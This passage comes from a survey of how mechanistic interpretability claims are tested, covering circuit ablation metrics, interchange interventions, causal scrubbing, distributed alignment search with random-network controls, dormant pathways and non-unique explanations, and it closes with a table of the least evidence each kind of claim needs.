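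The fourth used separating inputs. Each prompt contained two names, and the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first. In the pruning data, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The researcher pruned the model 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the pruning data. When both names had the same gender, the original model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the 77 circuits gave it a probability near zero.

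These results are evidence against the pruning procedure, not against weight-sparse training. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their average activity, whereas the researcher who ran the replication set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. One reader suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit could not depend on one convenient combination of deletions.

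### The ablation is part of the test

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score depends heavily on the ablation method. Their main example is a GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the circuit's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John", as a percentage of the same difference in the full model.

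The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they replaced the ablated activity with averages or with activity from another prompt, and whether they treated each token position separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

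Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's gives 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages (50% and 400%) gives 225%. In the GPT-2 circuit, scores varied so much between prompts that the average was good even though the circuit failed on many of them.

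Some of this sensitivity is legitimate. Replacing activations outside the circuit with averages preserves whatever is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit has to supply it. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only if the reader knows which ablation was used.

### Swapping intermediate states

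An interchange intervention copies an intermediate state from one run of a network into another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The proposed explanation is that the network stores *x* + *y* at a certain location and then adds *z*. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the state at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the explanation is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer for either input.

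This particular swap can't rule out every rival. The table shows what the network would output if the location held something else.

| What the location supplies | No swap | State from (4, 5, 6) | State from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| The whole sum | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With (4, 5, 6), a network that stores *y* + *z* would also output 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. The input (4, 5, 9) distinguishes all four possibilities, so the choice of inputs matters here too.

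The ideal result of a replacement test is that the network's behaviour doesn't change, but this also happens if the part being tested is useless. An interchange intervention has to change the behaviour in a particular way, so a useless part would fail. In the earlier XOR example, swapping the intermediate values would change the real network's final answer but not that of the one-step replacement. An interchange intervention is also a stronger test than checking whether a state contains some information, because the network may never use that information.

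*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model that was 88% accurate at judging logical relations between sentences with words like "every" and "some". Its internal states partly behaved like the steps of a logical procedure, while those of a recurrent network with 46% accuracy did not.

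### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation. The explanation must specify which differences between inputs matter to each part of the network. Researchers then replace each part's activity with its activity on another input that should be equivalent for that part. Suppose a network adds *x*, *y* and *z*, and a location matters only through *x* + *y*. Replacing its state on (1, 2, 3) with its state on (0, 3, 8) should then leave the output at 6. Parts marked irrelevant in the explanation get activity from unrelated inputs, so the test can reveal that the network needed them. Vague explanations pass too easily. For example, an explanation that treats no two inputs as equivalent allows no replacements, so it can't fail. The full test must also treat every path through the network separately, which is often impractical because,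 as Miller and colleagues note, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Random networks as a control

An intermediate value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. DAS learns which directions in a network's internal state to swap by adjusting them until the swaps give the answers the explanation predicts. The search itself may therefore produce the agreement with the explanation.

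DAS normally uses a linear map to translate between the network's states and the explanation's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof relies mainly on the fact that a hidden state usually retains enough information to recover the whole input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer itself and produce a hidden state that makes the network output that answer.

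They also showed this in practice with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With linear maps, accuracy tracked the model's own performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only after full training.

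A random-network control can therefore show when a match comes from the alignment map rather than from anything the network learned. If an explanation passes the control, the match depends on something the network learned, but the explanation may still be wrong. Linear maps are not completely safe either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Testing on unfamiliar inputs gives further protection, because the flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

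### Interventions that activate a dormant pathway

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a state that combines two kinds of information. Suppose the state is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. Later layers ignore the first number and respond to the second, which is 0 for both inputs.

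A researcher now copies A's value into B, but only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two states along *v* is √2, so the new state is

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\,v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, which changes the output, even though neither input activated it. The change doesn't show that the network uses this direction to tell A from B. Copying A's whole state would reveal the problem, because it leaves the second number at 0 and doesn't affect the output.

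Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the task about John and Mary. DAS identified a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that the layer really contains two routes that normally cancel out, because their results suggest that such directions exist in almost any feed-forward layer between two components that exchange information. DAS also found a direction in the residual stream, the running sum that all the layers read from, and that direction passed further tests of its role, so they don't reject the method.

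In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

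*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a model that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to measure how often such pathways mislead researchers. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them.

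In a task about choosing pronouns, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. This doesn't show how often natural pathways mislead researchers, because Liu and Chen designed the planted ones to have large effects.

On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures of how natural the altered state looks did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen instead kept later units within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When they compared a success that depended on a planted pathway with one that did not, the first scored higher 82–100% of the time. But the test was unreliable when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

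In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one version of DAS on a subject–verb agreement task. That version deliberately avoided the directions most likely to carry the real signal, so it was unusually likely to find a wrong pathway. The low figures are encouraging for ordinary use, but the test could have missed pathways it is bad at detecting.

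### Networks with known mechanisms

A method is more credible if it finds the right answer where researchers already know it. Researchers can create such a case with Tracr, which compiles a program written in RASP directly into a transformer's weights. Miller and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms on two transformers compiled this way, one that reverses a list and one that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x".

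In earlier tests, none of the three algorithms fully recovered the circuits. Miller and colleagues found that the supposedly correct circuits included a connection that carried only token positions. Setting this connection to zero destroys the position information, but replacing its activity with that from another input doesn't, because the positions are the same in every input. The algorithms replaced activity, while the supposedly correct circuits were based on setting it to zero. When the ablations matched and the circuits were defined by connections, all three algorithms recovered them perfectly. This is a useful check on the algorithms, but compiled models are tiny and lack the redundancy of trained ones.

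The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues is more realistic because it learned from text. Its individual neurons serve as the known answer. Transcoders recovered these neurons' output vectors better than sparse autoencoders did, and continued to do so when the researchers changed how many features could be active and how the method selected them. The autoencoders' average similarity to the correct vectors never rose above 0.469, although they could have learned those vectors.

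Knowing a network's neurons does not mean knowing its circuits. Korznikov and colleagues also searched for small groups of neurons that could reproduce individual predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But they found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so the concerns about pruned circuits apply too. In a follow-up test, forcing a neuron for hunger to a negative value made "eat" less likely. That neuron can never be negative in normal use, so the test may not reflect its usual role.

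### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether current criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, so it was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

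Many algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true but not both, and another checks separately whether each input is the only true one. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a perfect score could not show which one the network used.

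The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. It is unclear whether network size or training on several tasks would have the larger effect in a language model.

Some of these differences may not matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a sequence of tokens, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the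 circuits were different samples of the same computation.

A positive control makes this more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Their method detected that the two behaviours used different mechanisms. In the Pythia models, it could still have missed differences within a component or between token positions.

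They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the GPT-2 circuit that Miller and colleagues studied, however, keeping only the selected connections gave the higher score, so neither kind of ablation is always more lenient.

Whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly because its explanations can help people predict and control a model. Several incompatible explanations could be equally useful for prediction and control, but they could not all correctly describe how the model reaches its answer.

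### The least evidence each claim needs

The table gives minimum standards, based on the failures described above. Meeting one makes a claim reasonable but doesn't prove it.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| A surrogate gives the same answers as the network on a certain kind of input | High agreement on new inputs of that kind, clearly above a trivial baseline |
| A program predicts where a head attends | High similarity on new sentences, clearly above a program that always picks the first token |
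| A prediction depends on a particular word | A change in the prediction after removing or replacing the word in more than one way |
| A surrogate relies on the same inputs as the network | Similar responses when features that usually occur together are separated |
| A surrogate reproduces what a part contributes | Behaviour closer to the original than with deletion or a fixed average, including on inputs where the part matters most |
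| A location holds a value that the network uses | Interchange interventions that give the predicted answers on inputs that separate rival explanations, with a simple alignment map, a random-network control and a swap of the whole component |
| The network reaches its answer through certain steps | Successful interchange interventions at every step, plus a test that scrambles everything the explanation leaves out, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs |
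| Two circuits are different mechanisms | Different behaviour when each runs on the other's inputs, using a method that has detected a known difference elsewhere |
| An explanation is the only correct one | Evidence against every serious rival, which no current test can guarantee |
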